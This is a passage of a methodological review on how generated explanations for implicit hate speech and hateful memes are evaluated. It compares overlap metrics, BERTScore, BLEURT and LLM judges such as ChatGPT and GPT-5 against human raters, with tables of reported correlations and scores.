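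Chance could also strongly affect a ranking of only about 14 systems. By the usual approximation, BERTScore's correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about 0.45 to 0.94, and BLEU's 0.27 has one from about −0.3 to 0.7. The expert scores behind the ranking also rested on few explanations. If all the raters saw the same material, the survey covered 210 generated explanations, three for each of 70 texts, which is 15 for each of 14 systems. These were split between two datasets, and some had no ratings because the raters had rejected the reference. The middle of the table could easily come out in a different order in a second survey. BERTScore's lead over BLEU is less likely to be due to chance, because it appears on both datasets.

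### What the template did to the scores

A fixed template gives an advantage to any model that has learned its wording. Suppose the reference is "it contains the following implied statement: immigrants are lazy". A fine-tuned model writes "it contains the following implied statement: women are weak", and a zero-shot model writes "the post says immigrants do not work hard". The first explanation has the wrong target and stereotype, but it shares seven of nine words with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.78 and its BLEU is 0.61. The second explanation is right, but its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.24 and its BLEU is 0.

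Neutral posts are an even easier case. A fine-tuned model that recognises a post as neutral will probably reproduce the standard sentence word for word, so it should get full marks from every metric and expert. Some of the agreement in the table may therefore reflect only whether a system classified posts correctly, which an accuracy score would have shown without any explanations.

The template may also have inflated the correlations. Llama 2 with knowledge-guided fine-tuning got the best scores from both the metrics and the experts. If a metric agreed with the experts that the two fine-tuned systems came first and second of the 14, but ordered the other twelve at random, its correlation would average 0.37, which is higher than BLEU's on either dataset. Few-shot prompts presumably showed the models the template too. If the metric and the experts also agreed that the four few-shot systems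 came next, but not on the order within that group or among the remaining eight, the average would be 0.79, about the same as BERTScore's result on Latent Hatred. Di Bonaventura and colleagues do not report whether the systems fell into these groups, so this is only a possibility. If they did, a metric could reach a correlation of 0.80 by separating systems by how they were prompted or trained, even if it could not tell better explanations from worse ones within each group.

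### Rejected references

The raters judged 38.55% of the references not to be good explanations. This must be a share of their answers, because no whole number of texts out of 70 gives that figure. A list of words could fail as an explanation because HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words to justify a label, and the words often don't explain what the post implies about anyone.

These rejections matter more than the low agreement between raters. When a reference is bad, a good explanation should differ from it, so a metric that rewards similarity will rank worse explanations above better ones. The survey could not detect this because raters skipped the comparison whenever they rejected the reference. The correlations therefore describe how well the metrics work when the reference is good, but a researcher who runs BERTScore over a whole test set will be using the bad references too.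 Even for accepted references, raters judged only whether the two texts meant the same thing, so they could have given an explanation a lower score for including a true point that the reference missed.

The study supports choosing BERTScore over BLEU for ranking systems by how closely their explanations resemble references of this kind. It included no language model judge, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better than either metric.

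### Lower correlations on single explanations

Huang, Kwak and An (2022) also used Latent Hatred in *Chain of Explanation*, but they compared metrics with human ratings one explanation at a time. They fine-tuned five models with a prompt that confirmed the post was hateful and named the correct target group. With this prompt, BART's BLEU-1, which counts only single words, rose from 43.2 to 61.8. When they removed the target group from the prompt, it fell to 45.5. The references in Latent Hatred usually begin with the target group, so the prompt supplied part of the answer. A working moderation system would have to identify the group itself.

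Crowdworkers agreed so little about the quality of the explanations (alpha 0.14) that Huang and colleagues replaced them with three experienced research assistants. The assistants rated each explanation's informativeness and clarity from 1 to 7. The team removed 32 of the 100 explanations because the raters could not reach a consensus on them. Alpha for the remaining 68 was 0.35.

The rule for removing them came from *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021). In that earlier study, 85 people explained three diagrams of Bayesian networks, which show how some events affect the probability of others, such as a burglary or an earthquake setting off an alarm. Other participants rated the explanations on the same two scales. Clinciu and colleagues counted ratings of 5 or more as good and lower ratings as bad, and dropped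 an explanation if its numbers of good and bad ratings differed by one or less. With three ratings, an explanation is kept only if all three are good or all three are bad. This left 142 explanations out of about 250.

The table shows the correlations with informativeness reported by Huang and colleagues and by Clinciu and colleagues, alongside the survey's results for Latent Hatred. The ROUGE and BLEU figures from both studies are for ROUGE-L and BLEU-1.

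| | Di Bonaventura and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Clinciu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared | Systems | 68 explanations | 142 explanations |
| BLEU | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| ROUGE | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| METEOR | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| BLEURT | not tested | 0.50 | 0.39 |

BERTScore still beat the overlap metrics in both item-level studies, but by so little that the difference could be chance. METEOR, which came second in the survey, came last in both. BLEURT, a version of BERT trained to score a text's quality against a reference, did best in both, but even at 0.50 it would put many individual explanations in the wrong order.

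Two differences could explain why BERTScore's correlation with human ratings falls from 0.80 to below 0.40. Averaging over a system's explanations cancels errors, as it did for METEOR in translation. The studies also asked people different questions, and these metrics measure likeness to a reference, not informativeness. The studies can't separate the two effects. Low correlations for individual explanations are common, though. *e-ViL* (2021) compared metrics with human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations for tasks involving images, and the highest correlation was 0.293.

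Better references alone would not solve the problem. Clinciu and colleagues used as references only explanations with top marks for both informativeness and clarity, and removed every contested item, but the metrics' correlations with human ratings were still low. One of their diagrams shows how harvests and subsidies affect the cost of a product, and so whether people buy it. Raters gave a full explanation of it 7 on both scales, and gave 2 and 1.5 to another that ended "cost then buys??". BLEU-1 scored the bad explanation higher, at 0.28 against 0.18, as did ROUGE-L, at 0.24 against 0.12. BERTScore gave both 0.20. Of the five metrics compared above, only BLEURT ranked them correctly, with 0.51 for the good one and 0.30 for the bad one. The two-word versions of BLEU and ROUGE also scored the good one higher, but only at 0.09 against 0.

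These were human explanations of diagrams, with nothing hateful or implied in them. Explaining a coded post is probably harder and allows more variety, so there is little reason to expect the metrics to do better there.

### Usefulness as opinion and as speed

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also asked their experts, before and after the rating task, how useful and trustworthy they would find a system that explains its classifications. More than half chose "highly useful", the top of a five-point scale, before the task, but the most common answer afterwards was "moderately unuseful", one step from the bottom. The researchers report that ratings fell by an average of 47.78% for usefulness and 64.32% for trustworthiness.

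The 64% fall in trustworthiness is hard to reconcile with the scale. Most experts started at 3 or 4. A 64% fall from an average of 3.5 would end at about 1.25, which is possible only if roughly three quarters or more of them chose the lowest score, but the researchers report that "above 30%" did. They probably calculated the percentage in some other way, though it is clear enough that the ratings fell.

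Its cause is less clear. The experts had just read explanations from four models, three of them small versions and all much weaker than 2026 models, and most of the systems had no fine-tuning. They had also read the templated references, many of which they disliked, and the final questions asked about "these explanations" without distinguishing the references from the models' output. The wording also changed, since only the first questions asked for a comparison with receiving a classification alone. Without a control group, we can't tell how much each of these contributed.

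When asked what makes an explanation good, 11 of the 15 experts said coherence with human reasoning and three said coherence with the model's. One wrote that an explanation should "guide my own reasoning". Overall, the experts wanted plausible and useful explanations more than faithful ones, but a questionnaire can't establish whether an explanation guides anyone's reasoning.

In the Snapchat experiment, Calabrese and colleagues timed 25 professional moderators and found that their preferences did not always match their speed. Twenty-one preferred the posts with tagged words, but only nine were significantly faster with them. Thirteen showed no significant change and three were slower. All three had seen the tagged posts first, so they may have been slower because the material was still unfamiliar. The moderators' opinions of the bare policy rule matched the timings better. Twenty looked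 at it only when in doubt and three ignored it, and on average it saved no time.

Speed is also an incomplete measure of usefulness. Calabrese and colleagues deliberately gave a tenth of the posts wrong explanations and presented another tenth as violations when they weren't. The moderators noticed and complained, but they were no less accurate than without explanations. Whether an explanation is correct may therefore matter less to experienced moderators than to the crowdworkers whom GPT-3's arguments swayed. The moderators said that when they were unsure, it was usually because of slang, unknown symbols or missing cultural context. Calabrese and colleagues suggest that free-text explanations could make decisions in these cases more accurate, though not faster. Nobody has tested this with their moderators, and measuring how closely an explanation matches a reference could not show whether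 it is true.

### Different words for the same post

Di Bonaventura and colleagues needed one reference per post, and for HateXplain they built it from the words that annotators had highlighted. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much those highlights vary between annotators by dividing the number of words that two annotators both marked by the number that either of them marked. The average was 0.35 for HateXplain and 0.67 for a Portuguese dataset in which two experts judged comments about Brazilian politicians.

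One HateXplain post insults people who support immigration and Islamic refugees. Two annotators called it hate speech and one called it offensive. The third annotator marked five words, including "illegal" and "globalists". The second marked eight, adding "refugees", "culture", "idiot" and "liberal" but leaving out "illegal". The two lists share four of nine words, or 0.44, which is above the dataset average of 0.35. That average corresponds to an F1 of roughly 0.5, so a person who explained HateXplain posts by listing the offending words would score only about 0.5 against another annotator's list.

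The 30-point loss between one annotator's references and another's in Latent Hatred suggests that free text has the same problem. BERTScore can recover some of the loss caused by differences in wording, but not the loss that occurs when one annotator thinks a post is about refugees and another thinks it is about liberals, because those references mean different things.

People also disagree about explanations they did not write. Muscato and colleagues showed five people of different ages, genders and nationalities the words a model had highlighted in 40 posts, and reported low agreement among them. For a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the five people rated the plausibility of the highlights 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

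Muscato and colleagues want researchers to keep this variation instead of taking a majority vote. They weight each word by how many annotators marked it, so a word chosen by one person in three still counts. They accept that some disagreement is error. Sentences can't be averaged as simply. The nearest equivalent is to collect several references for each post, but this lets in the generic stereotypes that did well under Latent Hatred's maximum scores.

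Calabrese and colleagues take the opposite view. They assume that a platform's policy determines a right answer for each post, because the platform has to make one decision about it. If they are right, one reference written by someone who knows the policy could be enough to establish which rule a post breaks and whom it targets. Neither Latent Hatred nor HateXplain has references of that kind. Even with such references, two moderators who agreed on the rule could still point to different words as the evidence.

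## ChatGPT as a rater of human-written explanations

A model judge can grade an explanation without a reference, so a bad reference can't skew its rating. *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (Huang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) was an early direct test of such a judge. ChatGPT and trained people rated 300 explanations for informativeness and clarity, 100 from each of three datasets. e-SNLI contains explanations of why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. LIAR-PLUS contains justifications for verdicts on public claims, taken from fact-checking articles. For Latent Hatred, the explanations were the implied statements that annotators wrote.

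People wrote all 300 explanations, so the test differs from the usual task of grading a model's output. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore could not be used because there was no second text to compare each explanation with. So the results show how closely ChatGPT agreed with people, but not whether it did better than those metrics.

### Finding raters who agree

Huang and colleagues first tried Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They accepted only workers in the United States with at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98%. These workers still reached an alpha of only 0.139, about the same as the crowdworkers in *Chain of Explanation*, an earlier study by three of the same researchers.

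The team then recruited graduate students and trained them with examples of low, moderate and high quality. To qualify, candidates had to grade five explanations on both criteria and get nine of the ten answers right. Six of the eight passed on the first try and a seventh passed after more training. Three of these seven rated each explanation from 1 to 7, for 900 annotations in all. Their alpha was 0.721 overall and 0.68 on implicit hate.

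Some of that improvement came from the study's design, because raters were trained to apply one standard and removed if they didn't apply it on the test. A high alpha among these raters doesn't mean moderators or users would rate the explanations the same way. But the study couldn't have tested a judge without consistent raters.

### The prompt

The judge was the version of gpt-3.5-turbo that OpenAI released in May 2023. It is far weaker than the models available in 2026, so its scores do not show how well a current model can judge explanations.

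The prompt described the dataset, defined informativeness and clarity, and gave one example with high scores and one with low scores. It then presented the post, its label and the explanation, and asked for a whole-number score from 1 to 7 for each quality, with a short reason. For implicit hate, informativeness meant how relevant the explanation was to understanding why people would see the tweet as hateful. Clarity meant how clearly the explanation expressed its meaning. The prompt also stated that the tweet had already been classified as possibly hateful. Neither definition covered whether the explanation was true.

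The low-scoring example shows how easily raters can confuse clarity with informativeness. The tweet claimed to have a blueprint for a white political movement, and the explanation said this implied that white people like blueprints more than others do. The explanation misreads the tweet, but it is clear. Three people had still given it 1 out of 7 for both clarity and informativeness, and ChatGPT received it as an example of how to score.

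Huang and colleagues ran each prompt three times in separate sessions and averaged the scores, which made them less noisy than scores from a single run. They report an alpha of 0.743 between ChatGPT's ratings beside the 0.721 for people, but ChatGPT's figure measures its agreement with itself, not agreement between different raters. Its repeated answers therefore varied about as much as the answers of three trained people.

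### Correlations with the trained raters

Across the three datasets and two qualities, Pearson correlations between ChatGPT and the trained raters ranged from 0.636 to 0.888, and Spearman correlations from 0.502 to 0.849. Agreement was weakest on implicit hate, and weaker for clarity than for informativeness. Huang and colleagues suggest that the definition of clarity is ambiguous, which fits the blueprint example. In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) later left clarity out of a general rubric for explanations because they found it too vague. They instead used yes-or-no checks on narrower qualities, such as grammar, conciseness and whether the evidence is plausible.

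The weaker result on implicit hate may also come from the explanations themselves. They are short, and many of their scores fell between 4 and 7. When people give most items similar scores, small disagreements can change the order, so the correlation drops even if the judge's errors are no larger than elsewhere.

ChatGPT's lowest Spearman correlation, 0.502, is about the same as the best metric result in *Chain of Explanation*, BLEURT's 0.50. The comparison favours ChatGPT, though, because the human ratings used to test it were much more consistent.

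### Two, three and seven levels

Huang and colleagues next treated the ratings as categories, using two levels (below 4, and 4 or above), three levels, or all seven. They computed ChatGPT's F1 for each level, then averaged these scores, giving more weight to the levels people used more often. Their baseline always gives the most common human answer. The table shows ChatGPT's F1, with the baseline's in brackets.

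| | Two levels | Three levels | Seven levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness, logical inference | 0.88 (0.60) | 0.64 (0.30) | 0.36 (0.10) |
| Informativeness, misinformation | 0.97 (0.88) | 0.84 (0.77) | 0.53 (0.32) |
| Informativeness, implicit hate | 0.97 (0.96) | 0.87 (0.74) | 0.58 (0.28) |
| Clarity, logical inference | 0.85 (0.67) | 0.77 (0.43) | 0.51 (0.16) |
| Clarity, misinformation | 1.00 (0.91) | 0.90 (0.84) | 0.58 (0.50) |
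| Clarity, implicit hate | 0.95 (0.96) | 0.81 (0.71) | 0.46 (0.23) |

ChatGPT's F1 falls as the number of rating levels rises, and Huang and colleagues conclude that it aligns better with people on coarser scales. But the baseline's F1 falls too, because two raters are less likely to match when they have more answers to choose from. On implicit hate, ChatGPT's lead over the baseline for informativeness grows from 0.01 with two levels to 0.13 with three and 0.30 with seven.

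The F1 of 0.97 for implicit hate is therefore much less impressive than it looks. The trained raters scored about 97% of these explanations at 4 or above, so a program that called every explanation good would reach 0.96. The same program would beat ChatGPT at rating clarity.

Huang and colleagues also report the root mean square error, a typical size of error that gives large misses more weight. With two rating levels, its square is the share of wrong answers, so we can use it to estimate the number of mistakes. For informativeness on misinformation, ChatGPT made about three mistakes per 100 explanations and the baseline about eight. On implicit hate, where ChatGPT had the same F1 of 0.97, it made about four and the baseline about three. ChatGPT's F1 was still slightly higher than the baseline's there because it found some of the low-rated explanations, probably most of them, though it also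 marked down a few good ones. A platform would want a judge to find bad explanations, but only about three in 100 were bad, which is too few to test this ability.

With seven levels, ChatGPT matched the exact human score for informativeness on implicit hate far more often than the baseline did, but its misses were larger, so its root mean square error was higher (0.86 against 0.80). ChatGPT beat the baseline on both exact matches and error for both informativeness and clarity only with three levels, and its error for clarity was lower by just 0.01.

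ChatGPT scored the explanations on a seven-point scale, and the researchers merged its scores into two or three levels afterwards. The results therefore can't show whether it would have done better if asked for a yes or no. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the scale itself in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* and found that people and models agreed most closely on a scale from 0 to 5.

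A kappa would have revealed the skew, because a judge that always gives the same answer has a kappa of zero. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, used this measure on replies to hateful posts, a different kind of text from explanations. Their human ratings were skewed low, with experts giving about 95% of the replies a 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence. Four of the 12 open models they tested gave every reply a 1 in almost every setting, and so had a kappa of zero.

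Another model had the study's highest Spearman correlation, 0.43 for aggressiveness, but a kappa of only 0.07. It ranked the replies in roughly the right order but gave most of them the wrong score.

### Comparing two explanations

Huang and colleagues also showed ChatGPT and the trained raters pairs of explanations and asked whether the first was more informative (or clearer), less so, or equal. The two explanations could belong to different posts. The correct answer came from the earlier human scores, and the researchers grouped the pairs by how far apart those scores were. These are the F1 scores for implicit hate:

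| Gap in human scores | Informativeness, people | Informativeness, ChatGPT | Clarity, people | Clarity, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 5 | no pairs | no pairs | 0.70 | 0.76 |

ChatGPT did about as well as people. On average across the three datasets, people were ahead by 4.6 points out of 100 on informativeness, and ChatGPT was ahead by 3.1 points on clarity.

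Surprisingly, when the original scores of two explanations differed by one point, the research assistants' comparisons rarely matched the order of those scores, even though the same group had supplied them. Some assistants may have answered "equal", which counted as an error whenever the scores differed. Even so, a one-point difference on this seven-point scale seems to mean very little, and a judge that fails to reproduce it is not necessarily wrong. Both people and ChatGPT became reliable on informativeness only at a gap of four points, and Latent Hatred had at most 41 such pairs.

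The paper's abstract recommends comparisons, along with "dynamic prompting", which replaces the fixed examples in the prompt with the rated explanation most similar to the one being judged. The detailed results only partly support this. For direct ratings on the seven-point scale, dynamic prompting increased the errors on every dataset and cut the F1 for informativeness on implicit hate by 0.17, to 0.19. It improved comparisons on average, mainly on misinformation, but worsened comparisons of informativeness on implicit hate.

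Alali and colleagues also found no general advantage in asking models to compare replies. They converted each model's separate scores into preferences for the reply with the better score, and did the same with the experts' scores. When one model judged coherence, the preferences derived from its scores agreed with the experts' preferences with a kappa of 0.35, compared with 0.25 when it was asked directly which reply was better. Across all models and settings, the difference between the two methods was not significant.

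### Cost

The 900 human ratings took 30 hours and cost $450. ChatGPT's ratings took two hours and cost $2, but the researchers needed the human ratings to check them, and the human comparisons cost another $650. A team would save money by checking a model once and then using it to rate thousands of similar explanations. It would save less if each new kind of content needed its own check, as the differences between the three datasets suggest.

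### What newer judges do

In tests from 2025 and 2026, which cover many kinds of explanation, agreement between models and people varies widely and is highest on narrow questions. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) compared three models' yes-or-no ratings of 60 explanations of forecasts with the majority verdict of human raters. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on 91.7% of them (kappa 0.81), and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 93.3% (kappa 0.84). Judging by these figures, chance alone would have produced agreement on somewhat under 60%, so the high agreement does not depend on nearly all the answers being the same, as it does for implicit hate.

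How closely a model's ratings match people's depends on the criterion as well as the model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested model judges on explanations of what parts of a neural network do. Their agreement with human raters, measured by kappa, was 0.86 on whether the explanation got the task right and 0.75 on the quality of the description, but 0.48 on whether the plan for checking the explanation was sound. Human raters also agreed less with each other on that last criterion. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) tested model judges on 24 explanations of software failures. They similarly matched people well on causes and on what to do next, but less well on brevity, where the human raters were never unanimous.

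Specialist material can be harder to rate. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), model judges reached at best a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 with a legal expert, on only 30 documents. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and a small Mistral model on explanations of a flower classifier and concluded that such judges could not yet replace people. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had a model rate charts and texts that explain predictions, scoring eight qualities on a seven-point scale. Its ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.693 with human ratings. This is well within the range ChatGPT reached in 2023, but the material differs, so the results can't be compared to measure progress.

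Human disagreement is still a problem in newer studies. In *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026), five people rated explanations of fake news, and their alphas on four qualities were 0.36, 0.10, 0.13 and 0.12. They agreed much more on which methods explained best, with a Kendall's W (agreement between rankings, from 0 to 1) between 0.64 and 0.79. Ratings like these could be used to rank systems but would be a poor standard for judging single explanations.

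*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the newer comparisons. In it, 14 models and 216 people rated explanations of film recommendations on six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation". The best judge, a version of Grok 4.1, reached an alpha of 0.446 with people and a Kendall rank correlation of 0.409. The people barely agreed with each other, with alphas ranging from 0.043 to 0.111 depending on the type of explanation.

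People gave their highest average rating to a type of explanation that couldn't be true, because the model that wrote it knew neither the user's viewing history nor how the recommender worked and made up the user's tastes. The model judges ranked this type second of five. The only type based on the recommender's actual path to the film came last with both groups. Those explanations were also the shortest, at about one sentence, and both groups tended to prefer longer texts, so length may account for some of the result. Wardatzky and colleagues advise checking facts separately, because neither people nor models reliably noticed when an explanation was false.

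## Hateful memes: five model judges compared with human raters

A hateful meme often pairs an ordinary picture with an ordinary caption, and the insult comes from the combination. Explaining the meme requires stating what the picture and caption imply together, which may depend on recognising a person or an event.

### References of fourteen words

The main source of human references for memes is HatReD, a dataset described in *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes* (Hee, Chong and Lee, 2023). Four native English speakers explained the hateful memes in a collection that Facebook had released for research. They saw each meme with the kind of group it attacked, the type of attack, and names suggested by a Google image tool, so they could look up anyone they didn't recognise. Each explanation followed one of two fixed patterns. The more general pattern was a verb, the target,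 and what the meme implies about that target. The 3,304 references cover 3,228 memes and are 5 to 31 words long, with a mean of 13.62.

The annotators also rated each other's references for 1,200 of the memes. The references averaged 4.97 out of 5 for fluency and 4.81 for relevance, and all three raters gave the same relevance score 81.2% of the time. These ratings are far better than those of the templated references that AI researchers rejected in more than a third of cases. But the HatReD raters had trained together and discussed their low ratings after each practice round, so outsiders might give lower ratings.

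Counting matching words works badly when references are this short and models write paragraphs. Suppose the reference is "belittles women by suggesting that they are only good for housework". A model writes "belittles women by suggesting that they are bad drivers", which gives the wrong stereotype. Its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.70 and its BLEU is 0.58. Another model writes a correct 50-word paragraph that contains the reference word for word. Because the other 39 words match nothing, its ROUGE-1 F1 is only 0.36 and its BLEU is about 0.19. Scoring by recall alone would give the paragraph full marks, but it would also let models raise their scores by writing more.

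Extra references can't help much here. At most 76 memes in HatReD have more than one reference. Hee and colleagues say these memes have several because they attack several groups, so the extra references describe different attacks rather than rewording the same one.

Hee and colleagues fine-tuned several models on HatReD, which taught the models to write in its style, but the best BLEU was only 0.19 and the best ROUGE-L 0.39. One of the weaker models, which combined two older language models, wrote fluent sentences that often misdescribed the meme. Human raters gave it an average of 4.67 for fluency and 2.68 for relevance.

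### Ten systems and five judges

Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, used HatReD to compare explanations from ten systems. They started from two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that reads images and text, with three and seven billion parameters. They tested five versions of each:

- zero-shot, with no further training
- SFT, fine-tuned on the correct labels
- DPO, trained to prefer those of its own answers that ended in the right verdict
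- GRPO, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for the right verdict
- ExPO-HM, their own method, which adds fine-tuning on a written moderation policy, practice on attack types and targets before the simple hateful-or-not decision, and a reward for being confident when right and unsure when wrong

Every system wrote an explanation and then a verdict. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini judged the explanations from 0 to 10 against the HatReD references. Mei and colleagues then repeated the scoring with GPT-5 and three open models (Qwen3 and Gemma-3, each with four billion parameters, and gpt-oss, with 20 billion), and added BERTScore. These are the results for the seven-billion-parameter systems:

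| | Zero-shot | SFT | DPO | GRPO | ExPO-HM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| gpt-oss | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| BERTScore | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

All five judges ranked ExPO-HM first and GRPO second at both sizes, but their scores differ. On the prompt's scale, Gemma-3's 7.0 means an explanation captures most of the key points, while GPT-5's 5.0 means it captures some. A platform that required an average of 6 would accept ExPO-HM if it used two of the judges and reject it if it used any of the other three.

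The order of the middle systems also depends on the judge. At seven billion parameters, GPT-5, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 score SFT above zero-shot, gpt-oss scores it below, and GPT-4o mini scores the two equally. At three billion, GPT-5 and gpt-oss score DPO above SFT, while the other three score it below. Many of these gaps are 0.1 or 0.2 points. If scores vary by about two points from meme to meme, an average over HatReD's 246 test memes has a standard error of about 0.13, so gaps of that size could easily be due to chance.

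Whether training appears to make up for size depends on the judge, which would matter to somebody choosing a system. GPT-4o mini gives the small ExPO-HM model 5.1, slightly more than the large zero-shot model's 5.0. Qwen3 gives the small model 4.2, lower than its score for any of the large systems.

BERTScore spans only 0.52 to 0.65 across all ten systems, and Mei and colleagues call it less sensitive to subtle differences. But it ranks the systems in almost the same order as GPT-4o mini, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99 computed from the published averages. Every pair among the six scores has a correlation of at least 0.90. Much of this agreement comes from easy comparisons, since the large models mostly beat the small ones and ExPO-HM wins at each size. Still, the model judges added little to BERTScore for ranking these ten systems. Their scale has the advantage of describing scores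 in words, but the differences in level make those descriptions hard to rely on.

### What the judge reads

The judge receives the reference, the explanation and the system's verdict, and rates how well the explanation aligns with the reference. An explanation scores 9 or 10 if it captures all the key points, 5 or 6 if it captures some, and 0 if it is completely wrong or unrelated. The judge does not receive the meme, so it can check a claim about the picture only against a reference of about fourteen words.

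This rubric rewards coverage of the key points and has no penalty for adding something false to an explanation that includes them. Overlap metrics have the opposite weakness, because they lower a paragraph's score for every additional word, true or false. The model judge is therefore better suited to long explanations, but it may give too high a score to one that lists several possible insults, including the right one.

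Another problem is that a verdict of "not hateful" is always wrong on HatReD's test set, because HatReD covers only hateful memes. Mei and colleagues paraphrased their prompt to see whether the wording affected the results, but they also added a rule that an explanation with this wrong verdict can score at most 2. The original prompt also shows the judge the verdict but has no such cap.

With the cap, GPT-4o mini's averages moved by 0.2 at most, and ExPO-HM stayed first. Mei and colleagues take this as evidence that the wording hardly matters. But the paraphrase also asked for the judge's comment before the score instead of after it, so the effects of the different changes could have cancelled out. Or GPT-4o mini may simply have been giving these explanations 2 or less already. An explanation that calls a meme a harmless joke contradicts a reference that says whom the meme insults, so it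 should score badly with or without a cap.

Either way, the average partly measures detection. Suppose two systems each score 7 for their explanation when they recognise a hateful meme and 1 when they miss it. If one recognises 65% of the memes and the other 85%, their averages are 4.9 and 6.1, although their explanations of the memes they recognise are equally good. That gap is larger than the one between GRPO and ExPO-HM.

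Mei and colleagues don't report scores for correctly detected memes alone, so it is uncertain how much of the real gap comes from detection. ExPO-HM's F1 for detection was 81.1, against 74.5 for GRPO. If ExPO-HM caught about 7% more of the hateful memes, that would explain roughly 0.4 points of the one-point gap, using the same scores of 7 and 1. Detection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because an earlier detector, RA-HMD, had an F1 of 80.2, close to ExPO-HM's, but its explanations scored only 5.5 with GPT-4o mini, against 6.2 for ExPO-HM.

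Because HatReD includes only hateful memes, it also can't measure false alarms. A system that invents an insult in a harmless meme doesn't lose points, because HatReD has no reference explanation for that meme. Users who want to appeal a removal would care about those invented explanations.

### People rated two of the ten systems

Mei and colleagues had people rate explanations from the large GRPO and ExPO-HM models. Three crowdworkers with a degree and some knowledge of memes read each pair of explanations in random order. They also saw the meme, its target and the HatReD reference. They first judged whether the verdict followed from the explanation, and found that it did in 96% of cases for GRPO and 100% for ExPO-HM.

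A verdict can follow from a poor explanation, though. One meme showed dogs with a caption calling them a group of men. ExPO-HM correctly labeled it hateful and gave an explanation consistent with that label, but the explanation included an irrelevant charge of "speciesism", or prejudice against animals.

The crowdworkers then rated how helpful each explanation was for understanding the meme, from 0 to 4. GRPO's explanations averaged 1.6 and ExPO-HM's averaged 2.2. The scale defines 2 as usable only with major edits and 3 as usable with light editing, so a moderator would have to rework most of the explanations even from ExPO-HM. The raters agreed well for this kind of task, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, perhaps partly because they had all read the same reference.

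Rescaled to ten points, the human averages are 4.1 and 5.5. GPT-5 gave 4.1 and 5.0, and GPT-4o mini gave 5.2 and 6.2. GPT-5's scores are closer to the human ones, but the two scales have different definitions for each step, and people rated helpfulness while the models rated similarity to a reference.

The human ratings support the claim that ExPO-HM explains memes better than GRPO. They can't show which judge is best, because all five judges and BERTScore ranked that pair the same way. The judges disagreed about zero-shot, SFT and DPO, which the human raters didn't rate. Mei and colleagues could also have correlated the judges' scores with human ratings of individual explanations, but they report only averages. The study therefore gives no evidence that any judge could pick out a bad explanation in a moderation queue.

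They did compute a correlation between GPT-4o mini's scores and another automatic measure, which they call conditional decision entropy. This is how uncertain a system remains about its verdict after writing an explanation, and calculating it requires no reference. The value is near zero when the system is almost sure. Across 60 results from different systems and training runs, lower uncertainty went with higher judge scores (Spearman correlation −0.81).

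This result holds across systems, but the measure can fail within a single system. GRPO's average uncertainty was slightly lower when its verdict was wrong (0.226) than when it was right (0.278). ExPO-HM showed the expected pattern, with 0.048 when wrong and 0.019 when right, but its training had rewarded that pattern. A confident verdict also does not show that the explanation names the right target.

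### Splitting the score into dimensions

A single score from 0 to 10 doesn't show what is wrong with an explanation. In 2026, two studies replaced it with several narrower scores.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, also used Qwen2.5-VL and the HatReD references. Their method, ProKDA, first teaches the model background knowledge about memes, drawn from Wikipedia, and only then trains it to detect hateful ones. The judge scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for informativeness, readability, soundness (valid reasoning that fits the meme and the reference) and persuasiveness. Three master's students who had annotated hateful memes before rated the explanations too. The table shows the averages for the untrained model and for ProKDA, in that order:

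| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 2.93, 4.25 | 2.20, 3.83 | 2.35, 3.94 |
| Readability | 4.34, 4.78 | 4.50, 4.87 | 4.47, 4.79 |
| Soundness | 2.83, 4.23 | 1.98, 3.56 | 2.14, 3.67 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.73, 4.21 | 2.08, 3.74 | 2.39, 4.06 |

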